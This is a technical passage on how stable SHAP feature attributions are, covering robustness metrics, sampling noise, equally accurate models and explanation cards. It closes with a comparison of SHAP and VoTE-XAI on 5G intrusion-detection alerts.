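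Smoothing the model has a similar drawback. *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* shows that composing an unstable model with a kernel, a function that smooths it, gives strictly more robust explanations, but they explain the smoothed model rather than the one that made the decision. The loss of faithfulness can be small. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) smooths the explanations themselves and reports slightly lower faithfulness for some methods on the usual metrics. It also reports much higher faithfulness on "robust" metrics, but the paper proposes these metrics itself, and they favor the robustness that smoothing adds.

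Stability is also a poor guide to accuracy. In tests by Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues, LIME was far less stable than SHAP but on average came closer to the models' true scores by all three similarity measures. They conclude that researchers should study the two properties separately.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise that matters for only some pictures. An engineer debugging the classifier should see the noise in the explanation, but someone who wants to understand the objects should not, and may need explanations that are even more stable than the model. A lender checking for strange behaviour at the five-year mark is in the engineer's position and would want to see the jump. The owner of one of the firms sees only a single attribution,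 so can't see the jump, and is more likely to need a warning that the scores hold only on one side of the five-year mark.

### Later measurements

More recent metrics change what counts as a neighbour, how to measure the difference between explanations, or what varies between them.

A search for the worst neighbour can end at an unrealistic input. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024), Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues therefore generate neighbours that resemble the observed data and average a robustness score over them. The score lies between 0 and 1, so it can be compared across datasets, unlike the unbounded Lipschitz estimate. They did not test SHAP because earlier studies, including the one from 2018, had found it unstable.

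Conti and colleagues describe three relative metrics, which compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input, in the model's internal representation of the input, or in the model's raw output. The third, relative output stability, separates scores that change sharply along with the prediction from scores that change sharply without it. The dispute above depends on this distinction.

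Distance between attributions can also be a poor measure of the changes people notice. If two features' scores change from 0.31 and 0.30 to 0.30 and 0.31, the distance is tiny but the top feature is different. If they change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.1, the distance is about 20 times as large but the order stays the same. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues argue that distance-based measures don't match human perception for this kind of reason, and they measure whether the most important features stay at the top of the ranking.

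Conti and colleagues' own metric, from August 2026, measures how much an explanation varies when it is repeated on the same input. They ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 instances per dataset and measured how much the resulting score distributions overlapped. An explanation is $k$-stable if the distributions of its top $k$ features are almost completely separate, so that their order can be trusted. The local Lipschitz estimate can't isolate this kind of instability, because it mixes random variation with real differences between neighbours. SHAP did best of the methods tested. With random forests, it was at least as stable as LIME for every instance in two datasets, where its scores were practically identical from run to run, and for 74% and 96% of instances in the other two. SHAP can therefore be highly repeatable, but two neighbouring applicants can still get perfectly repeatable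 explanations that conflict with each other.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, from February 2026, measures average drift, the typical distance between explanations before and after an ordinary disturbance. The disturbances include adding small random noise to the input, adding a redundant feature, retraining the model and moving to the next step in a time series. The retraining test can detect instability that a comparison of neighbours under one fixed model can't. Retraining can also change interventional SHAP scores because, according to Lin and colleagues' results, two models that agree on every realistic case can still get different scores if they disagree on the artificial combinations.

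Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are two methods for explaining neural networks. The results below are for drift under noise on recordings of brain activity, motion-sensor data and electricity demand, and lower is better.

| Method | Brain activity | Motion sensors | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.949 | 0.755 | 0.977 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
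| Random scores | 7.07 | 32.56 | 6.36 |

The preprint lists SHAP among several widely used methods with serious reliability failures, yet SHAP drifts less than the other two explainers on all three datasets. Some other results are harder to trust. SHAP's drift after retraining is −0.29 on the motion-sensor data, but the preprint defines drift as an average of distances, which can't be negative. MCIR, the method that comes out best, has zero drift by construction.

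The preprint acknowledges that an explainer returning the same list for everyone would get a perfect score. Such an explainer would also have a local Lipschitz estimate of 0 and an astuteness of 1. SHAP can't return the same list for everyone unless the model gives everyone the same prediction, because its scores must add up to a different total whenever the prediction changes.

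## The same case explained repeatedly

Comparing the explanations of two neighbours only makes sense if each neighbour would get the same scores in a second run. SHAP scores often change between runs because most software evaluates a random sample of feature sets, reference rows, or both. If two runs for one applicant rank different features first, a similar difference between that applicant and a neighbour isn't evidence about the model. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) calls agreement between repeated runs stability and agreement between similar inputs robustness, and notes that robustness requires stability.

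*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often repeated SHAP runs disagree. One example is a loan applicant whom a neural network rates a bad credit risk with probability 0.94. In five runs with the same model and the same applicant, six different features appeared among the top three, and none appeared there more than three times. The score for the number of existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from eleventh to second. This applicant's explanations varied unusually widely. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

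### Separating the explainer from the model

Hwang and colleagues used four datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants), Diabetes (392 patients), ACS Income (45,960 people in Virginia) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers). They trained a decision tree, a random forest, a boosted tree ensemble and two neural networks on each dataset. One of the neural networks was an FT-Transformer, which is designed for tables.

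Each run has two random seeds, one for training and one for the explainer. The explainer's seed mainly determines which 100 reference rows are sampled. Some runs used the same trained model and changed only the explainer's seed, to isolate the explainer's effect. Others retrained the model with a new seed and kept the explainer's seed, to isolate the effect of training. Five seeds give five attributions per person, and so ten pairs to compare.

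They measured disagreement by the Euclidean distance between attributions, the overlap between the top three features, and a comparison of the full rankings that gives more weight to the top. To judge whether a disagreement was large, they compared it with artificial ones. The distance baseline compares two random divisions of a total score of 0.4 among the features, and the ranking baseline compares two slightly shuffled copies of the same order. When they tested the neural networks with 100 or more reference rows, they found what they call an "illusion of stability", in which at most 0.2% of pairs exceeded the distance baseline in any configuration, but the top three features changed far more often.

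However, the two baselines aren't equally strict. By their formula, the distance baseline for German Credit starts at about 0.13, which is more than any single score in the example above. The baseline for the top three starts at 0.298 on a scale where replacing a single feature already counts as 0.5. Every change in the top three therefore exceeds it, and the baseline adds nothing to a plain count of changes. The counts are easier to interpret. These are for the FT-Transformer with 100 randomly chosen reference rows:

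| Dataset | People explained | Two runs differ in the top feature | At least one of five runs differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

If a study of Give Me Some Credit explained each borrower once, with a fresh sample of rows each time, about 43% of pairs of borrowers with identical data would get different top features from the sampling alone.

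Retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer did on German Credit and Diabetes, but less on the two large datasets. An early version of the paper attributed this to dataset size, but the revised version makes no causal claim. Scores also varied more for neural networks than for tree models, which is consistent with Conti and colleagues' finding that repeat runs with random forests were almost identical on two datasets.

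Repeated explanations of the same case can differ even when the prediction is confident. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, feature rankings for people with predictions above 0.9 or below 0.1 could vary at least as much as rankings for people near 0.5. Hwang and colleagues suggest this may happen because some features have nearly equal scores, so very little noise is enough to reorder them.

Shortening the list doesn't solve the problem either. When explanations on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features were limited to ten non-zero scores each, two runs for the same patient shared only about five of their ten features on average. The top three features differed in roughly 80% of pairs of runs.

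### Sampled feature sets

KernelSHAP first takes the feature sets that carry the most weight, then fills the rest of its sample at random. Kelodjou and colleagues describe a case with 15 features and a budget of 1,200 sets. KernelSHAP starts with all 240 sets that contain one or two features, or all but one or two. It then draws the other 960 at random from the remaining 32,526, so they differ from run to run.

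Their remedy is to work through the groups in order of size until the budget runs out. The next group, with three features present or three absent, has 910 sets, which all fit in the budget, so only the last 50 draws are random. If the budget ends exactly where a group ends, no draws are random, and in their tests 20 repeat runs then always selected the same features.

The smallest such budget uses only the sets with one feature present or one absent. It gives the same scores every time, but they can be wrong. Kelodjou and colleagues compared them with exact SHAP values using $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for scores no better than giving every feature the same value. For random forests, the average $R^2$ was 0.99 on Boston housing data and 0.02 on credit-card data, though the credit-card average comes from only ten cases.

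### Sampled reference rows

Even if SHAP evaluates every feature set, the scores depend on which reference rows it draws. Each score is then the average of the scores each row would give on its own, so its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of rows.

In the lending model, the payment record of the firm just over five scores 0 against a reference firm with a good record. Against a firm with a bad record, it scores 1 if that firm is young and 2 if it is old. These scores have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so their average is 3/4, as before, and their standard deviation is 0.83. Averaging over 100 random rows reduces the standard deviation to 0.083, so repeat runs would mostly give scores between about 0.6 and 0.9. The difference of 1/2 between the two firms is far too large to be sampling noise.

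Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested this on a network that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients. They drew 100 new reference samples at each of several sizes. Increasing the sample size from 100 rows, the number suggested in the SHAP documentation, to 1,000 cut the variance of the scores for age by a factor of about 14. The features in the middle of the ranking over all patients changed places most. Computing SHAP with 1,000 rows takes about ten times as long as with 100, because the time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

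Feature rankings stabilize more slowly than scores as the number of rows grows. On Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues raised the number of rows from 100 to 1,600, which should cut the random error in the scores to a quarter. The share of pairs of explanations with different top-three features fell only from 49% to 19%. With ten features in the dataset, the budget of 1,024 covered every feature set, so the disagreement came entirely from the choice of rows.

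Using cluster centres instead of random rows can hide the problem. When Hwang and colleagues tested this, the scores barely changed between runs, but in many configurations they were further from those computed with the full training data.

### What exact computation removes

"Exact" can mean that SHAP evaluates every feature set, or that it also averages over every row of the reference population. Even TreeSHAP, which is exact in the first sense, gives the same case different scores if each run uses a new sample of rows.

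| Cause of the variation | Every feature set evaluated | Every reference row used as well |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled feature sets | Disappears | Disappears |
| Sampled reference rows | Remains | Disappears |
| Choice of reference population | Remains | Remains |
| Retraining | Remains | Remains |

Hwang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On Diabetes, they used all 313 training rows and all 256 feature sets, and the share of pairs above the baselines rounded to zero. On German Credit, they used all 790 training rows but only 1,024 of the 65,536 feature sets. The top three still changed in about 9–13% of pairs for the neural networks, probably because the feature sets were sampled, since every run used the same rows.

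More computation cannot determine which reference population is right. In *The Dynamics of Explainability* (2024), Pawar, O'Reilly and colleagues explained the prediction for one heart patient against the training data and against three alternatives: a balanced mix of predicted classes, only patients with the same prediction, and only patients with the other prediction. The alternative explanations had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.69 with the one based on the training data, so about one pair of features in six changed order. They report no repeat runs, so noise may account for part of this difference. The rest comes from the change of reference population. Restricting the reference data to similar cases is also a deliberate choice of reference population.

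### Equally accurate models

If a bank retrains its model every month, two similar applicants who apply a month apart get explanations of different models, so their SHAP values can conflict even when computed exactly.

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), Brunet, Anderson and Zemel studied such differences on two credit datasets and one car insurance dataset. For each dataset, they trained 100 models that differed only in their random seeds. They also collected the best 36 of 1,224 models from a search across several model types and settings. They used the same reference rows and sampling to explain every model, so two identical models would have received identical explanations.

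They counted a contradiction when a feature in one model's top five had the opposite sign in the other model. On the UCI credit-card data, with 100 reference rows, models that differed only in their seed contradicted each other 9.3% of the time, and models from the wider search 54.9% of the time. On the insurance data, the figures were 0.6% and 23.6%. Because the feature only had to be in one model's top five, its score in the other may have been close to zero in some of these cases.

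Agreement on the prediction was a poor guide to agreement on the explanation, and on two of the datasets the correlation between them was close to zero. Brunet and colleagues show why correlated features in a linear model are especially prone to contradictory explanations. If income and savings rise together, the model can shift weight from one to the other with almost no loss of accuracy, and the smaller coefficient may even turn negative.

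Later studies looked for the source of these disagreements. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that 35.4% of pairs of models with equivalent predictions had explanations with a rank correlation below 0.5, and argues that the type of model is the deciding factor. Explanations can also differ between models of the same type. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), changing only a network's initial weights often produced markedly different attributions even when the predicted class was the same. Accepting slightly less accurate models barely changed how much the explanations disagreed.

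Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show in *The Attribution Impossibility* that equally good models can rank two features in opposite orders when those features are interchangeable in the data. They prove that no ranking can therefore reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They propose averaging SHAP importances over at least 25 retrained models, which shows interchangeable features as tied. In their tests, fewer than 1% of rankings reversed with this method. Their results mostly concern importance across a whole dataset, and the average describes a group of models rather than the one used to decide an applicant's case.

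### A check with repeated runs

Sarpong and Commey advise ruling out differences in setup before interpreting a disagreement. Only different orders from the same method with the same settings point to an unstable method. The same precaution works for neighbours:

1. Use one trained model and one reference population for both neighbours, with all its rows if the cost allows.
2. Explain both neighbours with the same random seed, so that they share any sampled rows and feature sets.
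3. Repeat this with several other seeds. A single fixed seed makes a result reproducible, but it also hides the noise, because every run returns the same list.
4. For each feature, compare the difference between the neighbours' average scores with the spread of each neighbour's own scores. Count a conflict only if the difference is larger than both spreads.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. Applicants A and B differ by $500 in yearly income, and five runs give these scores:

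| Run | Income, A | Income, B | Debt, A | Debt, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.30 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.32 | −0.15 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.32 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.30 | −0.13 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Someone who saw only run 3 would report that income helped A and hurt B, and someone who saw only run 4 would report the reverse. The averages for income differ by 0.01, well within the spread of 0.07, so the explanations don't conflict on income. The averages for debt differ by 0.17 and the larger spread is 0.05, so that difference is real for this model and this reference population.

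Sharing a seed makes the comparison more sensitive, because part of the random error is the same for both neighbours and cancels out. In the lending model, the difference between the two firms' payment-record scores has a standard deviation of 0.094 if each firm gets its own 100 reference rows, and 0.05 if they share them.

The range between the highest and lowest score tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of spread with more than a few runs. With exact computation the spread is zero and any difference would pass, so the check also needs a minimum difference that matters to the reader. The same minimum would keep small random errors from inflating the local Lipschitz estimate.

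## A heart-disease model and a 43-year-old patient

Even conflicts that persist across repeated runs are harmful only when someone applies one person's scores to another case. In their 2026 paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues work through the conclusions a doctor might draw this way. The doctor doubts a heart-disease model's prediction and checks the SHAP scores for anything that contradicts medical knowledge. The patient is 43, and age has a score of −0.22.

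The patient is hypothetical, but the plots come from models trained on the UCI heart-disease data, which combine records from several hospitals. Günther and colleagues merged the four recorded degrees of disease into one class, "sick". They explained the models' raw output, where a value above zero means "sick". For boosted trees, this output is normally the logarithm of the odds, so a SHAP score of −0.22 multiplies the odds of disease by about 0.8.

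The doctor may infer three things:

- Stability: similar patients of about the same age have similar scores for age.
- Extrapolation: age scores zero for a 53-year-old patient, so the 43-year-old would have a higher predicted risk if he or she were older.
- Monotonicity: the scores rise with age, so the predicted risk does too.

All three concern the model's behaviour, not the causes of heart disease. Extrapolation and monotonicity also require a dependence plot, which plots each patient's age against their SHAP score for age, with one dot per patient. In the plot for the whole dataset, most patients around 43 have scores between about −0.3 and −0.1, and the scores rise with age.

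### Opposite scores at the same age

That plot supports the stability inference, at least for its model, a sum of 100 boosted trees of depth 3. A random forest of 100 trees with no depth limit, trained on the same data, gives a counterexample. Günther and colleagues plotted the forest's age scores for one patient and the 50 nearest neighbours. Some scores were positive and others negative, even among neighbours of the same or nearly the same age.

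Their formal definition of local stability needs a region $U$ around the explained patient $x_0$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ for each feature. The scores are locally stable if

$$|\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x_0)|\le\varepsilon_i$$

for every feature $i$ and every case $x$ in $U$. Because the scores add up to the prediction minus a constant, the prediction can then differ from the patient's by at most the sum of the tolerances. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.05 each, no prediction in the region is more than 0.5 away. Similar predictions don't guarantee stable scores, though, as the two lending firms showed.

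*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) illustrates the same failure with two patients who have similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same prediction. The boundary between the two predicted classes is so irregular near them that each gets a different top feature. To address this, the paper proposes giving the scores an uncertainty estimate that accounts for the complexity of the nearby boundary.

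Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang also report that small, realistic changes to the input can cause large shifts in SHAP scores (*Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, 2026). They generated neighbours with a program called DiCE and kept the nearest ones. But DiCE looks for cases in which the model reaches a different decision, so part of the shift is unavoidable.

### A rising plot and a falling prediction

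The counterexample to the other two inferences comes from the boosted model, so it doesn't depend on an extreme choice of model. For another group of 50 neighbours, the dependence plot again rises with age. But when Günther and colleagues changed only the age of the patient in the middle of the group, the model's prediction fell as age increased.

The plot compares the age scores of different people, while the test changes one person's age and records the whole prediction, which is the sum of all the scores. If increasing the person's age lowers the other scores by more than it raises the age score, the prediction falls.

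This can happen because, in Bordt and von Luxburg's decomposition, a feature's score includes only half of each of its two-feature interactions, while the prediction includes the whole interaction. Suppose a made-up model uses only age and exercise-induced angina (chest pain during exertion), the two are independent, and half of the patients have angina. Raising age from 43 to 53 adds 0.3 through age's main effect. The interaction subtracts 0.4 for patients with angina and adds 0.4 for the rest.

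| Patient | Age score at 43 | Age score at 53 | Change in angina score | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With angina | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Without angina | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.70 |

The age score rises for everyone, but the prediction falls for half of the patients. More data wouldn't help, because the plot is already exact.

Günther and colleagues suspect something similar in the real model. Among the same neighbours, those with exercise-induced angina had scores between 0.3 and 0.5 for that feature. They all had the same value for it, so other features must have caused the variation. Age may be one of them, but the plot doesn't establish that.

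The paper's third model is additive because it consists of 300 trees of depth 1, each splitting on a single feature. All the dots lie on one curve, so it is safe to extrapolate, and to assume monotonicity wherever the curve keeps rising.

The counterexamples come from different patients, and the stability failure comes from a different model than the other two. They show that each inference can fail on real medical data, but not how often this happens or whether all three would fail for the same patient.

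### When a score depends only on its own feature

Few useful models are additive everywhere, but a doctor may only need the model to be roughly additive among patients like this one. Günther and colleagues measure this through the scores. The score of feature $i$ is approximately invariant to changes in the other features, within a region $U$ and up to an error $\varepsilon$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{U}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{U}(\phi_i(X)\mid X_i)\bigr]\le\varepsilon$$

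To compute the left side for age, we group the patients in the region by age, take the variance of the age scores within each group, and average over the groups. The result is zero if patients of the same age always have the same age score.

Local stability limits how much a score can change, whatever the cause, while invariance allows the age score to change a lot with age, as long as little else changes it.

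Their theorem states that if all $d$ scores meet this condition, there is an additive model $h$ whose mean squared error in the region is at most $d^2\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{U}\bigl[(f(X)-h(X))^2\bigr]\le d^2\varepsilon$$

The model $h$ is the average prediction plus one function, $h_i(x_i)$, for each feature $i$. This function gives the mean score of feature $i$ among the cases in $U$ where that feature has the value $x_i$.

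To prove the bound, let $r_i=\phi_i-h_i$ be the part of a score that its own feature doesn't explain. The scores add up to $f$ minus the average prediction, so $f-h$ is the sum of the $r_i$. Squaring this sum gives $d^2$ products $r_ir_j$. The mean of each $r_i^2$ is the unexplained variance of that score, which is at most $\varepsilon$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of $r_ir_j$ is at most the square root of the product of the means of $r_i^2$ and $r_j^2$, so it is also at most $\varepsilon$. Adding up the $d^2$ means shows that the mean of $(f-h)^2$ is at most $d^2\varepsilon$.

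With ten features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, each score typically differs by at most 0.1 from the value its own feature predicts, but the factor $d^2$ raises the bound on the squared error to 1. That allows a typical error of 1 in the prediction, which is large for a model that classifies a patient with an output of 0.565 as sick. If the deviations were uncorrelated, the cross terms would vanish and the typical error would be at most about 0.32. But the bound can't be improved in general, because in Kumar and colleagues' product model every feature has the same score, $f(x)/d$. All the deviations are therefore identical, and the squared error over the whole population is exactly $d^2$ times the variance of one score.

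The theorem also works in only one direction within a region. Take the original lending model and let $U$ contain only firms over five years old. The prediction for these firms is just the payment record $x_1$, so the model is additive in $U$. The scores are $3x_1/4$ for the record, $x_2/4$ for collateral and $(x_1-x_2)/4$ for age. The age score still varies between −1/2 and 1/2, depending on the two marks, because SHAP also averages over younger firms outside the region. Günther and colleagues prove a partial converse, but it requires the model to be close to additive for all the combinations SHAP evaluates. If the model never differs from an additive function by more than $\delta$ on those combinations, the unexplained variance of each score is at most $4\delta^2$.

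### What an explanation rules out

The case for adding a region to an explanation rests on an earlier theoretical result. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked what someone learns about a model from one explanation. They start with a class of functions the model might belong to, such as all decision trees. The first set contains the functions in that class that make the same prediction as the model for the patient. The second contains only the functions in the first set that also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set is strictly less complex than the first.

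"Complex" means able to fit arbitrary labels. Draw $n$ random cases, give each a random label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1, and look for the function in the class $\mathcal F$ whose outputs agree best with the labels. The average agreement is the Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

If the model is known to be linear, a single SHAP list is enough to determine the coefficient of every feature whose value differs from the mean. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful to the model but adds no information beyond it.

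The 2025 paper proves that SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A patient's scores depend only on the average prediction and on the predictions for cases that share at least one exact value with the patient. With continuous features, a new case will almost never share one. A deep tree can therefore put a tiny leaf around each new case, predict anything there, and adjust its predictions elsewhere to keep the average and the patient's scores unchanged. So the doctor's list of scores is compatible with any predictions for any finite number of other patients.

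Even in an additive model built from deep trees, which has no interactions between features, one patient's SHAP score for age may not indicate the scores of similar patients. SHAP recovers the age function at the patient's age, but unless the function's complexity is limited, its value may be completely different for a patient one day older.

For a single tree with limited depth, SHAP becomes informative once $n$ is large enough. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so fitting enough random labels can use them all, leaving no freedom to match the average that the scores imply. This result doesn't cover the boosted heart-disease model, which is a sum of 100 such trees. The negative results don't apply exactly either, because they assume continuous data, and many patients have the same sex or the same age in whole years.

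A stability region changes the result because it constrains the predictions for more than one case. Suppose the output is a probability, the patient's prediction is 0.7 and the tolerances add up to 0.1. Every prediction in the region must then lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The explanation now rules out a deep tree that predicts 1 for some case in the region, so the remaining functions can fit fewer labels. The 2026 paper proves that SHAP scores with such a region are informative even among all trees or all continuous functions, if the region has positive probability and the tolerances are small enough.

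However, "small enough" is a weak condition. For a prediction of 0.7, the tolerances only have to add up to less than 0.7. If they add up to 0.69, the explanation still counts as informative, even though it rules out only predictions below 0.01 in the region. The proof also uses only the range of predictions that the tolerances imply, so a statement that everyone in the region has a prediction between 0.6 and 0.8 would pass the same test without dividing anything among the features. Informativeness is a minimum requirement, as the 2025 paper points out, and doesn't measure how much the doctor learns.

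### How the card is built

An explanation card combines the usual output of an explanation method with a statement of where it applies and how to read it. The provider of the explanation, who can run the model as often as necessary, does the checking. For SHAP, Günther and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Find the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, measuring distance by the largest difference in any one feature. The box that contains them is the region, and the card lists its limits.
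2. Compute SHAP scores for everyone in the region and plot them separately for each feature, with the patient's own dot highlighted.
3. Fit a curve to each plot with a small random forest that sees only that feature. The curve estimates $h_i$, the feature's part of the additive model.
4. For each case in the region, vary the feature within the region's limits, keep everything else fixed, and record the prediction. Shift the resulting curve so that it passes through that case's dot. Two dotted lines mark the highest and lowest of these curves at each value.

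The envelope, the space between the dotted lines, shows how well the plot describes changes in the prediction. Suppose the patient's dot is at −0.22 and the dotted lines at age 53 are at −0.05 and 0.15. Raising the patient's age to 53 would then change the prediction by between +0.17 and +0.37, so extrapolation is justified. If the lines were instead at −0.50 and 0.40, the change could be anywhere from −0.28 to +0.62, so the plot wouldn't show whether the prediction would rise or fall.

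One of the paper's example cards has a narrow envelope, and according to its text, the scores and the fitted curve roughly reflect how age affects the prediction. The envelope is very wide for the patient whose prediction fell with age, a sign that the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of age. A card for the deep random forest also has a huge envelope. Günther and colleagues give no numerical limit for "too wide", so the provider has to choose one.

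The paper also has a card for counterfactual explanations, which can be much simpler. In its example, a decision tree trained on German credit data rejects an applicant who would get the loan with savings of 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, higher savings would also work as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but changes in other features, such as the applicant's job, may alter the decision. The card's advice also applies to similar applicants younger than 26.5 with no checking account and savings below 100 marks. These limits come directly from the tree's branches, so the advice holds for every applicant within them.

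The SHAP card's guarantee is weaker. Local stability must hold for every possible case in the region, but the card is checked only against the neighbours in the data. A new patient between two of them could still have a very different score, especially under a deep random forest. According to the 2025 paper, a set of uninformative explanations stays uninformative however many are added. To claim the theorem's guarantee, a provider would need limits that hold throughout the box, as they do on the credit card.

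### What the card costs and leaves unsolved

Two neighbours with opposite SHAP scores for age keep those scores, and the plot on each one's card shows the disagreement without resolving it. The doctor has good reason not to rely on the age score, but still has no usable answer about age.

The card also makes a dense explanation longer. Each feature needs a plot with about 50 dots, a curve and two dotted lines, all of which the reader has to understand. A model with 280 features would need 280 plots. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP cards are more technical than counterfactual ones and hope that others will develop simpler versions.

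The region in the full example card covers men aged 29 to 62 with maximum heart rates from 120 to 202, too broad a group for a doctor to call "similar patients". Using fewer neighbours would usually make the region smaller and the envelope narrower, but the card would then apply to fewer people. Günther and colleagues suggest using the error of the additive approximation to choose a suitable region, and point to existing methods that search for regions without interactions. A provider who can choose the region could also shrink it until the plot looked reliable. The card prints the region's limits, so a reader can notice this, but only by checking whether the region is wide enough to be useful.

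A doctor who only wants to know what the model would predict if this patient were older can use the patient's own curve instead of the envelope. The curve gives the model's exact answer, and the provider has already computed it to draw the envelope. The two can differ a lot. On a lending card for firms over five years old, the collateral scores rise from −1/4 to 1/4 as the mark improves, and the dotted lines are flat at those two values. For a firm with good collateral, the card allows a fall of up to 1/2 if the mark turns bad, but the firm's own curve is flat because its prediction doesn't depend on collateral.

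The choice of reference population also matters, but the example card doesn't mention it. *We need to explain our explanations*, a separate proposal for "Shapley explainability cards", puts more weight on such choices. It starts from the question the reader wants answered and the parameters of the Shapley calculation, and calls for guidelines on what to disclose. How to translate a question into the right parameters remains open.

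Günther and colleagues also present the cards as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the provider's instructions must include the information deployers need to do this. A card could supply some of that information, including the limits of the explanation. This legal argument is the proposers' own, and the technical standards that will detail the requirement are still being developed.

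Günther and colleagues haven't tested the cards on users, so it is unknown whether doctors would read them correctly. They also leave to future work the question of which inferences people draw from SHAP plots. They cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues in which people found regional counterfactuals, which give ranges instead of single values, easier to understand. That partly supports the card for the credit example, but a range of savings is much easier to read than a scatter plot with an envelope.

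## Security alerts on 5G networks: long SHAP lists and short logical ones

An explanation card makes a long SHAP explanation even longer, but a security team with minutes to react to an attack needs a short one. In *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) compared SHAP with VoTE-XAI, a program for tree ensembles that returns feature values sufficient for the prediction. Nadjm-Tehrani helped develop VoTE-XAI.

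The models in the study monitor traffic on fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks and raise an alert when it looks like an attack. All are XGBoost classifiers, which are ensembles of boosted trees. The study used three datasets:

- 5G-NIDD has 92 features and covers port scans and floods of traffic that make a service unavailable.
- MSA has 478 features and covers attacks on the signalling between phones and the network, such as tracking a phone's location or draining its battery.
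- PFCP has 83 features and covers floods of requests to create, change or delete users' data sessions.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani explained 268 correctly raised alerts, with equal numbers for each attack type within a dataset. They kept the sample small so that they could check every explanation by hand.

### Values that guarantee the prediction

A set of feature values $E$ is sufficient if every possible input with these values gets the same prediction, whatever the other features are:

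$$x_i=c_i\ \text{ for all } i\in E\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x)=f(c)$$

Here $c$ is the case to explain, and $f$ returns a class, such as "attack", instead of a number. The full list of values is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone doesn't make an explanation short. VoTE-XAI also requires the set to be minimal, meaning that removing any one value would make it insufficient.

Minimal sets can be short because they only have to guarantee the class, while SHAP has to account for the whole output. Suppose a model adds up the effects of 21 features and raises an alert if the total is above zero. One feature contributes +5, and each of the other 20 can contribute anything between −0.1 and +0.1. Even if all 20 contribute −0.1, the total is 3, so the first feature's value alone guarantees the alert. SHAP can still give all 21 features a non-zero score.

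To find a minimal set, VoTE-XAI starts with all the feature values, leaves one out and checks whether the rest still guarantee the prediction. If they do, that value stays out, and otherwise it goes back in. It repeats this for each feature, and after one pass the set is minimal. Each check covers whole ranges of inputs at once, so VoTE-XAI doesn't have to run the model on every possible input.

The order of deletion can change the explanation. In the lending model, the firm just over five years old with two good marks has two minimal sets: payment record and age, or payment record and collateral. The firm just under five also has two: collateral and age, or payment record and collateral. If the program tries to delete age first, both firms get the same explanation, that both marks are good. If it tries collateral first and age last, the older firm's explanation is its payment record and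 age, and the younger firm's is its collateral and age. All these explanations are correct, but the order determines whether the two firms get conflicting ones.

Unlike a list of SHAP scores, a sufficient set also guarantees the same prediction for any other case with the same values. But the definition requires the values to match exactly, so if the set contains a mean packet size of 60 bytes, the guarantee doesn't cover traffic with a mean of 61.

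### Length and speed

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani counted the features with positive scores for SHAP and the values in one minimal set per alert for VoTE-XAI. They measured average run times on a separate sample of 3,600 alerts, using TreeSHAP.

| Dataset | Features | Positive SHAP scores | Values in one minimal set | Seconds per alert, SHAP | Seconds per alert, VoTE-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
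| 5G-NIDD | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| MSA | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 | 0.034 | 0.0017 |
| PFCP | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 | 0.030 | 0.001 |

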